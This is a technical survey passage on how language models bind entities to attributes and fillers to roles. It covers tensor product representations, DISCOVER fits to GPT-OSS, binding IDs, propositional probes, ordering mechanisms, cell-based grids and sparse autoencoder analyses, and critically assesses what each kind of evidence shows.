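The simplest encoding uses a separate vector for each pair of item and role, such as Alice-as-subject and Bob-as-object, as in the earlier example of people and cities. A dictionary method would learn one atom per pair, and no atom would stand for Alice in general.

Wattenberg and Viégas survey several decades of alternatives. One is to apply a different linear map to each role and add the results:

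$$h = A\,v_{\text{Alice}} + B\,v_{\text{Bob}}$$

The same matrix $A$ marks the subject in every sentence, and the same matrix $B$ marks the object. Swapping Alice and Bob gives a different vector, $A\,v_{\text{Bob}} + B\,v_{\text{Alice}}$. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations, the vectors $A v_i$ and $B v_i$ are nearly at right angles, so the inner product of $h$ with $A v_{\text{Alice}}$ shows whether Alice is the subject. The maps can also be nested. In "Carol knows that Alice sees Bob", the whole clause is the object of "knows", so Alice enters the sum as $BA\,v_{\text{Alice}}$.

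A dictionary method would learn two atoms for Alice from the simple sentences, $A v_{\text{Alice}}$ and $B v_{\text{Alice}}$. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates *echo features*. With $m$ items and two roles there would be $2m$ atoms, and nested sentences would add more. An analyst who didn't know the maps $A$ and $B$ would have no sign that two atoms represent the same person. This argument assumes an idealised case with independent items and random maps, but echo features could be tested for in a real dictionary. If one linear transformation paired up many apparently redundant features, that would be strong evidence for them.

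*Slots* are a special case in which each role has its own part of the space, so the outputs of $A$ and $B$ don't overlap. A dictionary would still contain one copy of Alice per slot, but each copy's location would reveal its role. However, a model could keep its slots in superposition, with no clear geometric boundary between them, which would make the location much harder to interpret.

The remaining option is multiplication. Suppose $x$ and $y$ describe two things, each as a sparse sum of features from a set of $m$. Their product contains a term for each feature of $x$ paired with each feature of $y$, so a dictionary method would have up to $m^2$ possible atoms to learn. Many of these pairs would be too rare to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", where "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough to find but the combination might not.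 They also point to Anthropic's first dictionary, which had one feature for prepositions in scientific texts and another for prepositions in texts about poetry, but no general preposition feature. Either products or ordinary feature splitting would explain this.

If the multiplication is between an item and a role, the result is again one atom per pair. A dictionary method would therefore produce the same kind of list for all four encodings, but the atoms on it would be related in different ways. If each pair has its own separate vector, knowing the atoms for Alice-as-subject, Bob-as-subject and Alice-as-object does not help predict the atom for Bob-as-object. With role-specific maps, a single transformation takes every subject atom to the matching object atom, so an analyst who has estimated it from other people's atoms can predict Bob's object atom from his subject atom.

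### Binding as multiplication

In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a general way to multiply fillers and roles, the *tensor product representation*. It binds a filler vector $f$ to a role vector $r$ by taking their outer product $f r^\top$, a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $f_a r_b$. The matrix for a whole structure is the sum over its pairs:

$$T = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top$$

Let Alice be $(1, 0)$ and Bob $(0, 1)$, and let the subject role be $(1, 0)$ and the object role $(0, 1)$. The verb adds the same term to both sentences, so we can leave it out. Then

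$$T_{\text{Alice sees Bob}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_{\text{Bob sees Alice}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row belongs to a person and each column to a role, so the subject is in the first column.

Real role vectors are unlikely to line up with the columns. Suppose that the object role is $(1, 1)$ instead. The two matrices become

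$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying either matrix by the subject role $(1, 0)$ now gives $(1, 1)$, a mixture of Alice and Bob. To recover the subject, we need the *dual vector* $u = (1, -1)$, whose inner product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Multiplying the first matrix by $u$ gives $(1, 0)$, which is Alice, and multiplying the second gives $(0, 1)$, which is Bob. The dual vector for the object role is $(0, 1)$. Recovering items with dual vectors is called *unbinding*, and it is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as roles.

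A network's activation is a vector of fixed length, not a matrix, so researchers add an outer linear map $W$ and a constant vector $b$:

$$h = W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top\Big) + b$$

Here vec stacks the columns of the matrix into one long vector. If we split $W$ into blocks $W_1, W_2, \ldots$, one for each entry of the role vector, a single pair contributes

$$W\,\text{vec}(f r^\top) = \Big(\sum_k r_k W_k\Big) f$$

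The bracketed term is a matrix that depends only on the role, so a tensor product with an outer map is equivalent to a set of role-specific linear maps. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major binding schemes of this kind are special cases of the equation for $h$. A good fit therefore can't show which of these schemes a network uses.

The equation is attractive because it reuses its parts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses the template "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", with 5 verbs and 77 nouns that can each be the subject or the object. Listing each filler-role pair separately requires $77 + 77 + 5 = 159$ atoms, while the equation requires 82 fillers and 3 roles.

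These counts leave out the outer map $W$. For their smaller models, Zhang and McCoy use 128 dimensions for fillers and 4 for roles, so $W$ has 512 columns, over three times as many as a dictionary of 159 atoms. These dimensions are also enough for the 82 fillers and 3 roles to be linearly independent. If they are, $W$ can map each filler-role pair to any vector, regardless of the others. When fitted to this template, the equation therefore includes the list of unrelated atoms as a special case.

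### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

McCoy and colleagues' method, DISCOVER, uses the equation to test trained networks. The analyst first chooses which roles to assign, such as each word's position in the sentence. She then fits the fillers, roles, $W$ and $b$ so that the equation reproduces the network's vectors as closely as possible. Finally, she replaces those vectors with the equation's output and checks whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

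The first tests used ten small recurrent networks trained to reverse lists of letters. With roles that count a letter's position from both ends, at least 99.98 per cent of outputs were correct after the replacement. Giving all letters the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, worked poorly. It worked much better for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

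The largest experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors in all 25 layers for the part of the prompt that varied. In the best role scheme, each token's vector represents that token and all earlier ones. A role therefore specifies both the position of the represented token and the position of the vector, such as "the subject noun, as represented at the verb". The model's accuracy with the replacement was within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

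A close fit doesn't prove that the fillers are shared between roles. McCoy and colleagues showed this by building an encoder that has an unrelated random vector for every pair of filler and role, which DISCOVER still fitted well. They could distinguish this encoder from one with real binding only by withholding some pairs when fitting the equation. For example, they might fit it to sentences where "scientist" appears only as an object, then use it to predict the vector for a sentence with "scientist" as the subject. These predictions failed completely for the encoder with unrelated vectors and succeeded for the one with real binding.

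They ran the same test on trained networks. An analyst who knows the words in a text's $n$ withheld pairs, but not their positions, could place them all correctly with probability $1/n!$. The results were well above this baseline for the full stops of seven language models, at least beyond the first layer, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. This is the best evidence that these models don't simply store a list of pairs. However, the pairs were withheld only when fitting the equation. The networks may have been trained on them, so the test doesn't show that a network would represent a new combination correctly.

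The result also depends on a penalty that pushes the fillers and roles into few dimensions. In three of the language models, accuracy on validation examples with five withheld pairs was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it. An equation with shared fillers and one without can therefore both fit the same vectors, and the familiar texts alone give no reason to prefer the first.

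The equation also makes it possible to move an item from one role to another. To move "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtract one pair and add another:

$$h' = h - W\,\text{vec}\big(f_{\text{polite}}\, r_{\text{obj. adj.}}^\top\big) + W\,\text{vec}\big(f_{\text{polite}}\, r_{\text{subj. adj.}}^\top\big)$$

They did this at every token whose vector should contain the adjective, and GPT-OSS then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to put sentences into the present tense, moving the adjective in this way succeeded 98 per cent of the time. The edits also worked in the other direction, turning "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Across 31 kinds of edit, of both fillers and roles, the average success rate was 90 per cent.

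An edit that appears to change a word's grammatical role might only change its position in the sentence. McCoy and colleagues tested for this with pairs of edits that both move an adjective from the fifth word to the eighth. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", this moves "popular" from the subject phrase to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", it moves "popular" from the object to a phrase that modifies the object. In the present-tense task, each edit always worked on its own kind of sentence and never on the other. The edits were less specific for sentences with relative clauses, where the wrong edit sometimes succeeded in more than half of cases, so these roles are not entirely independent of word order.

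Editing only the vectors at a word worked almost as well for changing its identity, but much less well for changing its role. The model seems to spread information about structure over several tokens, so studying one position at a time could miss part of it.

### Probes, analogies, autoencoders and patching from one equation

Zhang and McCoy ask whether the same equation can explain why other interpretability methods work. On sentences from their template, its $R^2$ was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three models that turn sentences into vectors, and between 0.64 and 0.74 for three language models' vectors at the full stop. They then derived four methods from the fitted equations.

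*Analogies* follow because everything but the changed pair cancels out. The difference between "the lawyer will see the chef" and "the doctor will see the chef" is

$$W\,\text{vec}\big((f_{\text{lawyer}} - f_{\text{doctor}})\, r_{\text{subj}}^\top\big)$$

whatever the verb and object are. A *linear probe* for the subject approximately inverts $W$, unbinds the subject role and compares the result with every filler. All these steps are linear, so they combine into a single matrix. A *sparse autoencoder* needs one such comparison for each pair, which gives 159 features. *Activation patching* between two sentences with different subjects amounts to adding the difference above.

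The derived versions performed much like the usual ones. The derived autoencoders had an average $R^2$ of 0.96, and the effects of derived and ordinary patches correlated above 0.999 in all three language models. Among the sentence probes, the largest gap was for the subject in ModernBERT, where the derived probe reached 90 per cent accuracy and a trained probe reached 99 per cent.

These results show that the contributions of subject, verb and object add up, but they provide little evidence about binding. A list of 159 unrelated atoms would also produce constant differences, working probes and effective patches, because none of the four derivations requires "doctor" to have the same filler as subject and object. Zhang and McCoy found evidence of sharing in another experiment, where they withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. On sentences containing these noun-role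 pairs, the average $R^2$ for the sentence-embedding models was 0.95, compared with 0.97 on familiar pairs. They didn't report this test for the language models, where the fit was already worse.

### What the fit leaves undetermined

Even if a network does bind fillers to roles, the fit can't recover a unique set of vectors for them. Take any invertible matrices $P$ and $Q$, and replace every filler $f$ with $Pf$ and every role $r$ with $Qr$. Each outer product becomes

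$$(Pf)(Qr)^\top = P\,(f r^\top)\,Q^\top$$

A new outer map can multiply by $P^{-1}$ on the left and by $(Q^\top)^{-1}$ on the right, then apply the old $W$. This cancels the change to the fillers and roles and leaves $h$ unchanged for every input. The data therefore determine the factors at best up to an invertible change of the fillers and another of the roles.

For example, Alice and Bob at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ could just as well be at $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Their cosine similarity would rise from 0 to 0.71, with no effect on any prediction. So neither the angle between two fillers nor the direction of a single filler is a property of the network. A penalty on the number of dimensions favours some choices over others, but that preference comes from the method. McCoy and colleagues regard these changes as superficial, like the change from metres to feet. This is reasonable if the question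 is whether a network has role-filler structure at all, but the changes matter more to an analyst who wants to compare the "Alice vector" from two separate fits.

The contribution of a whole pair, $W\,\text{vec}(f r^\top)$, is better determined because it doesn't change with $P$ and $Q$. If every sentence has exactly one subject, it can still shift by a constant, because we can add the same vector to all subject contributions and subtract it from $b$. This shift doesn't change the difference between Alice-as-subject and Bob-as-subject, which is all an analyst needs to replace one subject with another.

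The same ambiguity affects probes that try to factor known directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied the Othello model from the earlier discussion of linear probes. Ordinary probes represent its board with 192 directions, one for each of 64 squares in each of three conditions: empty, the current player's or the opponent's. The factored probe instead maps an activation to a matrix $B$ and scores each combination of square $s$ and condition $c$ as

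$$r_s^\top B\, f_c$$

With 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for conditions, the factored probe also reached 99 per cent accuracy, using 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Editing the board through either the factored probe or the ordinary directions changed the model's next moves as intended, with almost no errors.

Only the differences between a square's three scores affect a probe's prediction, so an ordinary probe needs just two directions per square, or 65,536 parameters in total. The factored probe uses about 14 per cent fewer, so the saving is smaller than it looks. With the full 64 dimensions for squares it saves nothing, and Lee and colleagues found that this version almost exactly reproduces the ordinary directions in another form. When they plotted the learned square vectors, they found a saddle-shaped surface that follows the rows and columns of the board. This is suggestive,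 but an invertible change could distort the surface without altering any prediction, so the shape needs support from evidence other than the probe's fit.

### Choosing the roles

In DISCOVER, the analyst supplies the roles, and a successful fit doesn't show that the network uses those particular roles. For example, roles that count from both ends of a list also fit a network that counts only from the left, because they include the position from the left. McCoy and colleagues reply that they want to know whether networks have role-filler structure, not exactly which roles the networks use, and that earlier work has shown how to learn roles automatically. But to identify a network's components, an analyst would have to remove roles until the fit failed, which McCoy and colleagues leave to future work.

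The best scheme for the code task had 3,771 roles, against 1,329 for the runner-up among schemes in which tokens represent earlier ones. The number of roles alone probably doesn't explain why it fit best, because larger schemes often fit worse than smaller ones. On lists of nouns, using the previous word as the role gives 301 roles, yet it fit the language models worse than 12 roles based on position.

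The fixed sentence templates are another limitation. McCoy and colleagues use varied sentences to compare role schemes but return to fixed templates for the tests with withheld pairs, because a noun withheld as a subject might otherwise appear at the same position in another role, which could give the answer away. Fixed templates make the test cleaner, but the results don't show how well the equation would describe ordinary text, where nobody has a full list of roles.

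The unexplained part of the vectors is harder to interpret. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is worse for language models because training doesn't optimise the vector at a full stop to represent the sentence. McCoy and colleagues argue that networks implement symbolic structure only approximately. In one experiment, they trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's full-stop vectors. It succeeded on 71 per cent of sentences with the real vectors and on 96 per cent with the equation's version of them. The equation evidently captures the information that the trained network uses and removes some noise. The experiment doesn't show what GPT-OSS does with the unexplained part.

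An autoencoder that multiplies features might find relations without any labels. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, adds a second component to a TopK autoencoder, with linear terms and a term for each pair of active features:

$$z_i\, z_j\, (v_i \odot v_j)$$

The feature strengths are $z_i$ and $z_j$, the learned vectors are $v_i$ and $v_j$, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Adding the component after training the autoencoder reduced the reconstruction error by 23 per cent on one layer of a three-billion-parameter model, but the linear terms, which treat each feature separately, accounted for 95.5 per cent of the correction. Training the autoencoder and the component together reduced the error by 41 per cent, again mostly through the linear terms. Intervening on one feature derived from the products affected formal and emotional words non-additively, but Claflin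 had selected that feature because it responded strongly to formality and emotion.

Even a larger contribution from the products would not solve the binding problem. The product of the strengths for Alice and Bob is the same in "Alice sees Bob" and "Bob sees Alice", because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. To distinguish the sentences, the autoencoder would have to multiply each person's feature by a feature for that person's role, so it would first have to learn the roles.

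## How language models bind entities to attributes in context

The role-filler equation represents a whole structure as a single vector. A language model, however, keeps a separate vector for every token. When it reads "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London.", it could attach one label to the vectors at "Alice" and "Paris" and a different label to those at "Bob" and "London". To find Alice's city, it would look for the city with the same label as "Alice". Since 2023, researchers have tested this idea and alternatives to it by swapping parts of activations and checking which answer the model then gives.

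### Binding identifiers

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) called such a label a *binding ID*. They proposed that the vector at the first entity encodes that entity and ID 0, and that the vector at its attribute encodes the attribute and the same ID. They also proposed that nothing else in these vectors affects the answers. Most of their tests used LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta. In a typical test, Alice was in the capital of France, Bob was in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name the city of one of them.

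One test replaced the vectors at "France", at every layer, with those at the first country in a text about other people, and kept the original text's other activations fixed. If the new country was Japan, the model should place Alice in Tokyo and leave Bob in Bangkok. The answers followed this pattern. If the model had found Alice's country by matching her name to a copy stored in the vector at the country, the swap should have failed, because the new vector came from a text about someone else.

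Another test checked whether the model pairs people with countries by their token positions. LLaMA models encode positions inside each attention layer, so an analyst can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector itself. If the model relied on position, swapping the apparent positions of Alice and Bob would swap the cities in its answers. Under the binding ID account, the answers should stay the same, and they hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, which was a general bias toward whichever country appeared later.

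Feng and Steinhardt then tested whether the model simply adds the ID to the vector:

$$h_{E_k} = f_E(E_k) + b_E(k), \qquad h_{A_k} = f_A(A_k) + b_A(k)$$

Here $E_k$ and $A_k$ are the entity and attribute of pair $k$, $f_E$ and $f_A$ give the vectors for their content, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are their ID vectors. Averaging over 500 samples cancels the content and leaves the difference $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap which person the model links to each country. This intervention reduced the share of answers that matched the original text from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, and exchanging the people's IDs instead had the same effect. Exchanging the IDs of both the countries and the people restored the share to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

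Additive IDs work only because the tokens have separate vectors. If the model added all four vectors together, the sum would be

$$f_E(\text{Alice}) + f_A(\text{Paris}) + f_E(\text{Bob}) + f_A(\text{London}) + b_E(0) + b_A(0) + b_E(1) + b_A(1)$$

and exchanging the two cities would leave it unchanged. A tensor product avoids this problem by multiplying instead of adding.

As with the role-filler pairs, these tests determine the ID vectors only up to a constant shift, so an analyst can measure the differences between IDs but not the IDs themselves. Many linear combinations of these differences also worked as new IDs, which suggests that the IDs aren't a fixed set of symbols. But when the two IDs in a text were too close together, the model mixed up the pairs.

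Models seem to use the same IDs for different tasks. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs and added back differences between IDs that they had estimated on another task. Accuracy was 80 per cent with differences from texts about favourite fruits and 71 per cent with differences from texts about coloured shapes. It was 88 per cent with differences from the original task and 31 per cent with random vectors.

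They also found an exception in the instruction-tuned model Tulu 13B, which classified film reviews by choosing from lettered options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". When they copied only the vectors at the end of "Negative" and the space after it from a prompt with the letters swapped, the model switched almost completely to the swapped letters. The text at those tokens was identical in both prompts, and a shared ID would have been too, so the vectors must have contained the letter or something specific to it.

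### Reading out whole facts

Finding pairs in a new text requires a way to tell whether an entity's ID matches an attribute's ID. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, looked for a matrix $H$ such that $b_E(k)^\top H\, b_A(k')$ is large only when $k = k'$. They first moved the two entities of a text to the midpoint between their IDs, and did the same with the attributes, so that the model could only guess. They then added a small vector $x$ to one entity and $y$ to its attribute, and subtracted the same vectors from the other pair. If $x$ and $y$ work as matching IDs, the probability $F(x, y)$ of the right answer rises above 0.5. The matrix of second derivatives,

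$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x, y),$$

therefore shows which directions at the entity go with which directions at the attribute.

In Tulu 2 13B, the 50 strongest of 5,120 directions were enough to exchange the bindings of any two of three people, although the researchers had computed $H$ from texts with only two. For comparison, they tested a subspace that gradient descent had optimised for successful swaps in texts with two people. It also exchanged the first two people, but failed for the second and third.

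A *propositional probe* combines $H$ with linear probes. The linear probes detect names, countries, occupations and foods at each token, and the propositional probe then assigns each attribute to the name with the most similar binding information. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple templates that gave three facts about each of two people. The probes recovered all six facts in 97 per cent of new template texts, 55 per cent of short stories and 26 per cent of Spanish translations. Asking the model directly worked better, at 100, 93 and 40 per cent. When 50 directions from gradient descent replaced those from $H$, the probes recovered all six facts in at most 1 per cent of texts.

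The probes were more useful when the model's answers were wrong. With the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text, the model gave all six facts, including who lived where, correctly for only 7 per cent of template texts, while the probes still recovered them from its activations for 98 per cent. However, the similarity score did not clearly separate the second person from the third in longer texts, and it partly reflected word order.

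### An ordering signal

The ID may simply be the order of mention. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used texts with seven boxes, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". Each text ended with a sentence for the model to complete, such as "Box Z contains the", and they collected the vectors at the box's letter in that sentence. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one of the main directions of variation in these vectors arranged the boxes by their order in the text.

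Moving the vector for "Z" along this direction changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone" after one step and to "map" after two. The answer was still "map" after three steps, then skipped to "string", the fifth object in the list, after four. Dai and colleagues suggest this happens because each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step may stay within one range or jump over the next.

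The direction tracks the order of the items, not just how many tokens came before them. Filler words at the start of a text change every token's position but not the order of the boxes, and the value along the direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler. The model numbers the items even when the text doesn't connect them. When Dai and colleagues replaced the statements with unrelated mentions, such as "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E", the values for boxes and objects remained strongly correlated, so the direction isn't a record of which things belong together. The model uses the numbers to find a box's contents.

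Swaps in the earlier experiments therefore cannot separate the two accounts if each entity has one attribute and the pairs come one after another, because the first pair then always has ID 0 and the second always has ID 1. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) gives related evidence from individual attention heads. Its prompts contained the same two pairs in either order and ended with the same entity. At that final token, the outputs of one group of heads depended mainly on whether the entity's pair came first or second, and hardly on which entity it was.

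### Three ways to find the answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that models use three mechanisms, only one of which relies on place in the order. The *positional* mechanism finds the number of the group that contains the queried item, then uses that number to retrieve the answer. The *lexical* mechanism uses the queried item as the key. The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word, which an earlier step has retrieved.

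The model needs something like the reflexive mechanism for some questions because attention can only look backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can include information about Tim, so the model can find it when asked what Tim loves. The vector at "Tim" can't include anything about tea, so to answer "Who loves tea?" the model must use something else, such as a pointer to "Tim" that it stored at a later token.

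A single swap can separate all three. The model is run on two texts, and the vector at the last token of the second is copied into the run on the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer.

| Place | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
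| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Normal answer | tea | pie |

If the copied vector contains "group 2", the model should answer "jam", the drink or food in the second group of the original text. If it contains "Ann", the answer should be "ale", because Ann loves ale in the original text. If it contains a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the model uses nothing in the vector, the answer should remain "tea".

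In Gemma 2 2B, with lists of 20 groups of three items each, the positional mechanism determined nearly all the answers for the first and last groups, but only about 20 per cent for groups in the middle. Many of the other answers for the middle groups came from groups close to the one this mechanism predicted, as if the model represented the group's position only roughly. The other two mechanisms mattered more for these middle groups. The model relied on the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first item of its group, mainly on the lexical mechanism when it was the last, and on both when it was the middle item.

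Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found that the positional account holds at the ends of a list but fails in the middle. Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments used only two pairs, one first and one last, so they could hardly have revealed the other mechanisms.

To check the evidence for the reflexive mechanism, the researchers tested whether the copied vector contained the word "pie" itself rather than a pointer to it. They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which doesn't appear in the original. A vector containing the word would still lead the model to answer "cod", but a pointer would not, because the original has no "cod" to point to. At the layer used before, the model did not answer "cod". One layer later it did, so by then the vector contained the answer itself.

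To predict the model's answers after a swap, they added the three mechanisms together. The score of the item in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms select. In the example, they are 2, 1 and 3. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$ whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list, while the other two terms each support a single group. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula scored 0.95 on average on combinations it had not seen in training.

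A positional mechanism that always selects exactly one group scored 0.44, less than the 0.5 for giving every group the same probability. This comparison understates the role of position, because a blurred positional term scored between 0.69 and 0.84 without the other two mechanisms. Much of the improvement therefore comes from allowing uncertainty about the group's position.

The balance also shifts with the length of the text. With up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal for the first half of the list nearly disappeared, except for the first group. A swap that works on a short list may therefore fail in a long document, even if the model represents the same facts in both.

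### Entities and relations on a grid

A single number per pair is not enough when an entity has several attributes. Suppose that, in a text, Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. To find the city where Jose lives, the model must use both the person and the relation. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) proposed that each attribute has two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation, and that each combination of indices has its own *cell*, a region of a small subspace.

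| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

They generated texts in five domains and labelled each attribute token with its two indices. They then used *partial least squares*, a regression method that finds a few directions along which the activations vary with the labels. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, two to five of these directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, around layer 15. Plotted along the two main directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities separated along one axis and relations along the other. As a control, they repeated the regression with random labels.

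The causal tests used an analogy, in effect "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?", instead of a direct question about where Jose lives, to keep the model from finding the answer by matching words. The relation index should come from "Perm" and the entity index from "Jose", and together they select the cell that contains Berlin.

In one test, researchers moved the vector at an attribute such as "Berlin" towards 10,000 different points on the plane and recorded the model's score for that attribute as the answer. The score was highest inside the attribute's own cell and fell smoothly with distance from its centre. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions also reduced accuracy sharply, while an equally strong disturbance in a random subspace had little effect. The random subspace is a weak control, because a few random directions out of thousands are unlikely to carry anything the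 model needs.

Steering is a stronger test because it predicts a particular new answer. Let $W$ project an activation $h$ onto the subspace, and let $s$ be the average difference between the projections of tokens with index $j+1$ and tokens with index $j$. The researchers replaced $h$ with

$$h^* = h + \alpha\, W^\top s$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They shifted the relation index at the example attribute, the entity index at the queried person, or either index at the last token. In each case the score of the original answer fell and that of the answer in the neighbouring cell rose.

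In a single running order of Phoenix, Perm, Austin, Berlin, the city after Perm is Austin, but on the grid, one step along the entity axis leads from Perm to Berlin. The score of the grid's answer rose, which favours two indices over one. This evidence is weaker than a count of the cities the model named, because the researchers measured only the scores of the original and expected answers.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the relation index is the attribute's place within a sentence. They kept the first entity's sentence unchanged and shuffled or removed attributes of the later entities. Directions learned from the altered texts predicted the indices in the originals with an $R^2$ of about 0.8, and the reverse also worked. So if Sean's birthplace comes before his home, Berlin keeps relation index 2 even when the text mentions it before Austin. In 13 further patterns, many with different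 relations for different entities, the $R^2$ was about 0.95.

But the relation axis isn't a pure count. In some texts, a person worked as a coach, served as an editor, hated being a guard and disliked being a student. The vectors for the first two jobs were similar within the subspace, as were those for the last two. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that the subspace also encodes meaning. If so, what they call an index partly describes the relation, which a regression on the numbers 1 to 4 would not show.

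Directions learned in one domain, such as cities, often predicted the indices poorly in another. The fit improved after the researchers shifted the activations by the average difference between the two domains. However, their formula shifts each cell separately, so that its average exactly matches that of its counterpart. This guarantees some improvement even if the two grids share only their labels.

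The analyst supplies those labels, and must know which words are entities, which relations the text contains and in what order they first appear. The method therefore can't discover an unexpected scheme in an ordinary document. The texts came from templates or from GPT-4o-mini. Dai and colleagues don't explain how the model assigns the indices, for example when a word is an attribute in one sentence and an entity in the next.

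### What a sparse autoencoder finds

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, presented at a 2026 conference, tested whether sparse autoencoders, which don't need such labels, would find a binding code on their own. It used a small model whose whole computation is known, with two layers of attention and no MLP. The model reads a list of facts, each with an entity, a relation and an answer, then receives a relation and an entity and returns the matching answer without error.

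At the end of each fact, the first layer writes an *address*, which encodes the entity and the relation, and separately a *payload*, which encodes the answer. The second layer compares the query with every address and copies the payload of the one that matches. A linear probe reads the combination of entity and relation from the address with 100 per cent accuracy. The average address for entity $e$ and relation $r$ is very nearly a sum,

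$$\text{address}(e, r) \approx \mu + u_e + v_r,$$

which explains 99.8 per cent of the variance between the combinations.

*Investigating Relational Composition*, a project report on a model with the same design and results, describes the interventions in more detail. When the researchers copied the right fact's address onto another fact, the model did not clearly favour either answer, as expected if both facts now matched the query. When they also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the other answer. On average, the right answer's score went from 24.5 above the other answer's to 24.5 below it.

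They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 1,024 features, eight of them active at a time. The reconstructions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, and *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports that they preserved the model's full accuracy. But no feature cleanly represented a joint address. The project report measures this with the F1 score, which is 1 if a feature is active on all the right cases and no others. After the first layer's outputs were added to the residual stream, the best features averaged 0.958 for payloads but only 0.195 for joint addresses.

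The low score for joint addresses is less damaging than it looks. If an address is a sum of an entity vector and a relation vector, the ideal dictionary has an atom for each entity and each relation and none for their combinations. Suppose there are 100 entities and ten relations, which would give the 1,000 combinations in the experiment. A perfect feature for one entity is then active on ten combinations, so for any one of them it catches every case but is right only a tenth of the time. Its F1 score is

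$$\frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 0.18,$$

close to what the researchers measured.

The scores for the separate parts are more worrying. In the output of the attention head that writes the address, where nothing else interferes, the best features averaged 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations, although a linear probe could identify both perfectly from the same vectors. The autoencoder kept the information the model needs, but divided it into different parts from those in the sum that describes the model's own code so well.

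F1 scores measure only whether a feature is active, so they would miss codes that store information in how strongly features are active. In the small attention-only transformer of *Order by Scale*, the order of two items depends on their relative strengths. For example, $2v_A + v_B$ could stand for "A then B" and $v_A + 2v_B$ for "B then A". The same two features are active in both cases, so a list of active features would not show the order. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* reports that autoencoders trained on a model of this kind learn features whose strengths reflect the order, so an analyst could find it by comparing those strengths.

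### Subspace, index scheme or mechanism

These experiments support some claims about what has been identified more strongly than others, and claims about the subspaces are the least certain. Ransome's *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds* reports preliminary work on Qwen3 14B, using texts about up to six people and their drinks. Linear probes at the names read each person's place in the order with 98 per cent accuracy, but exchanging the three main directions of these probes between two names changed no answers at any layer he tested. Another three-dimensional subspace, which he trained to change the answers, also showed the people's order and changed the answers in 86 per cent of held-out cases.

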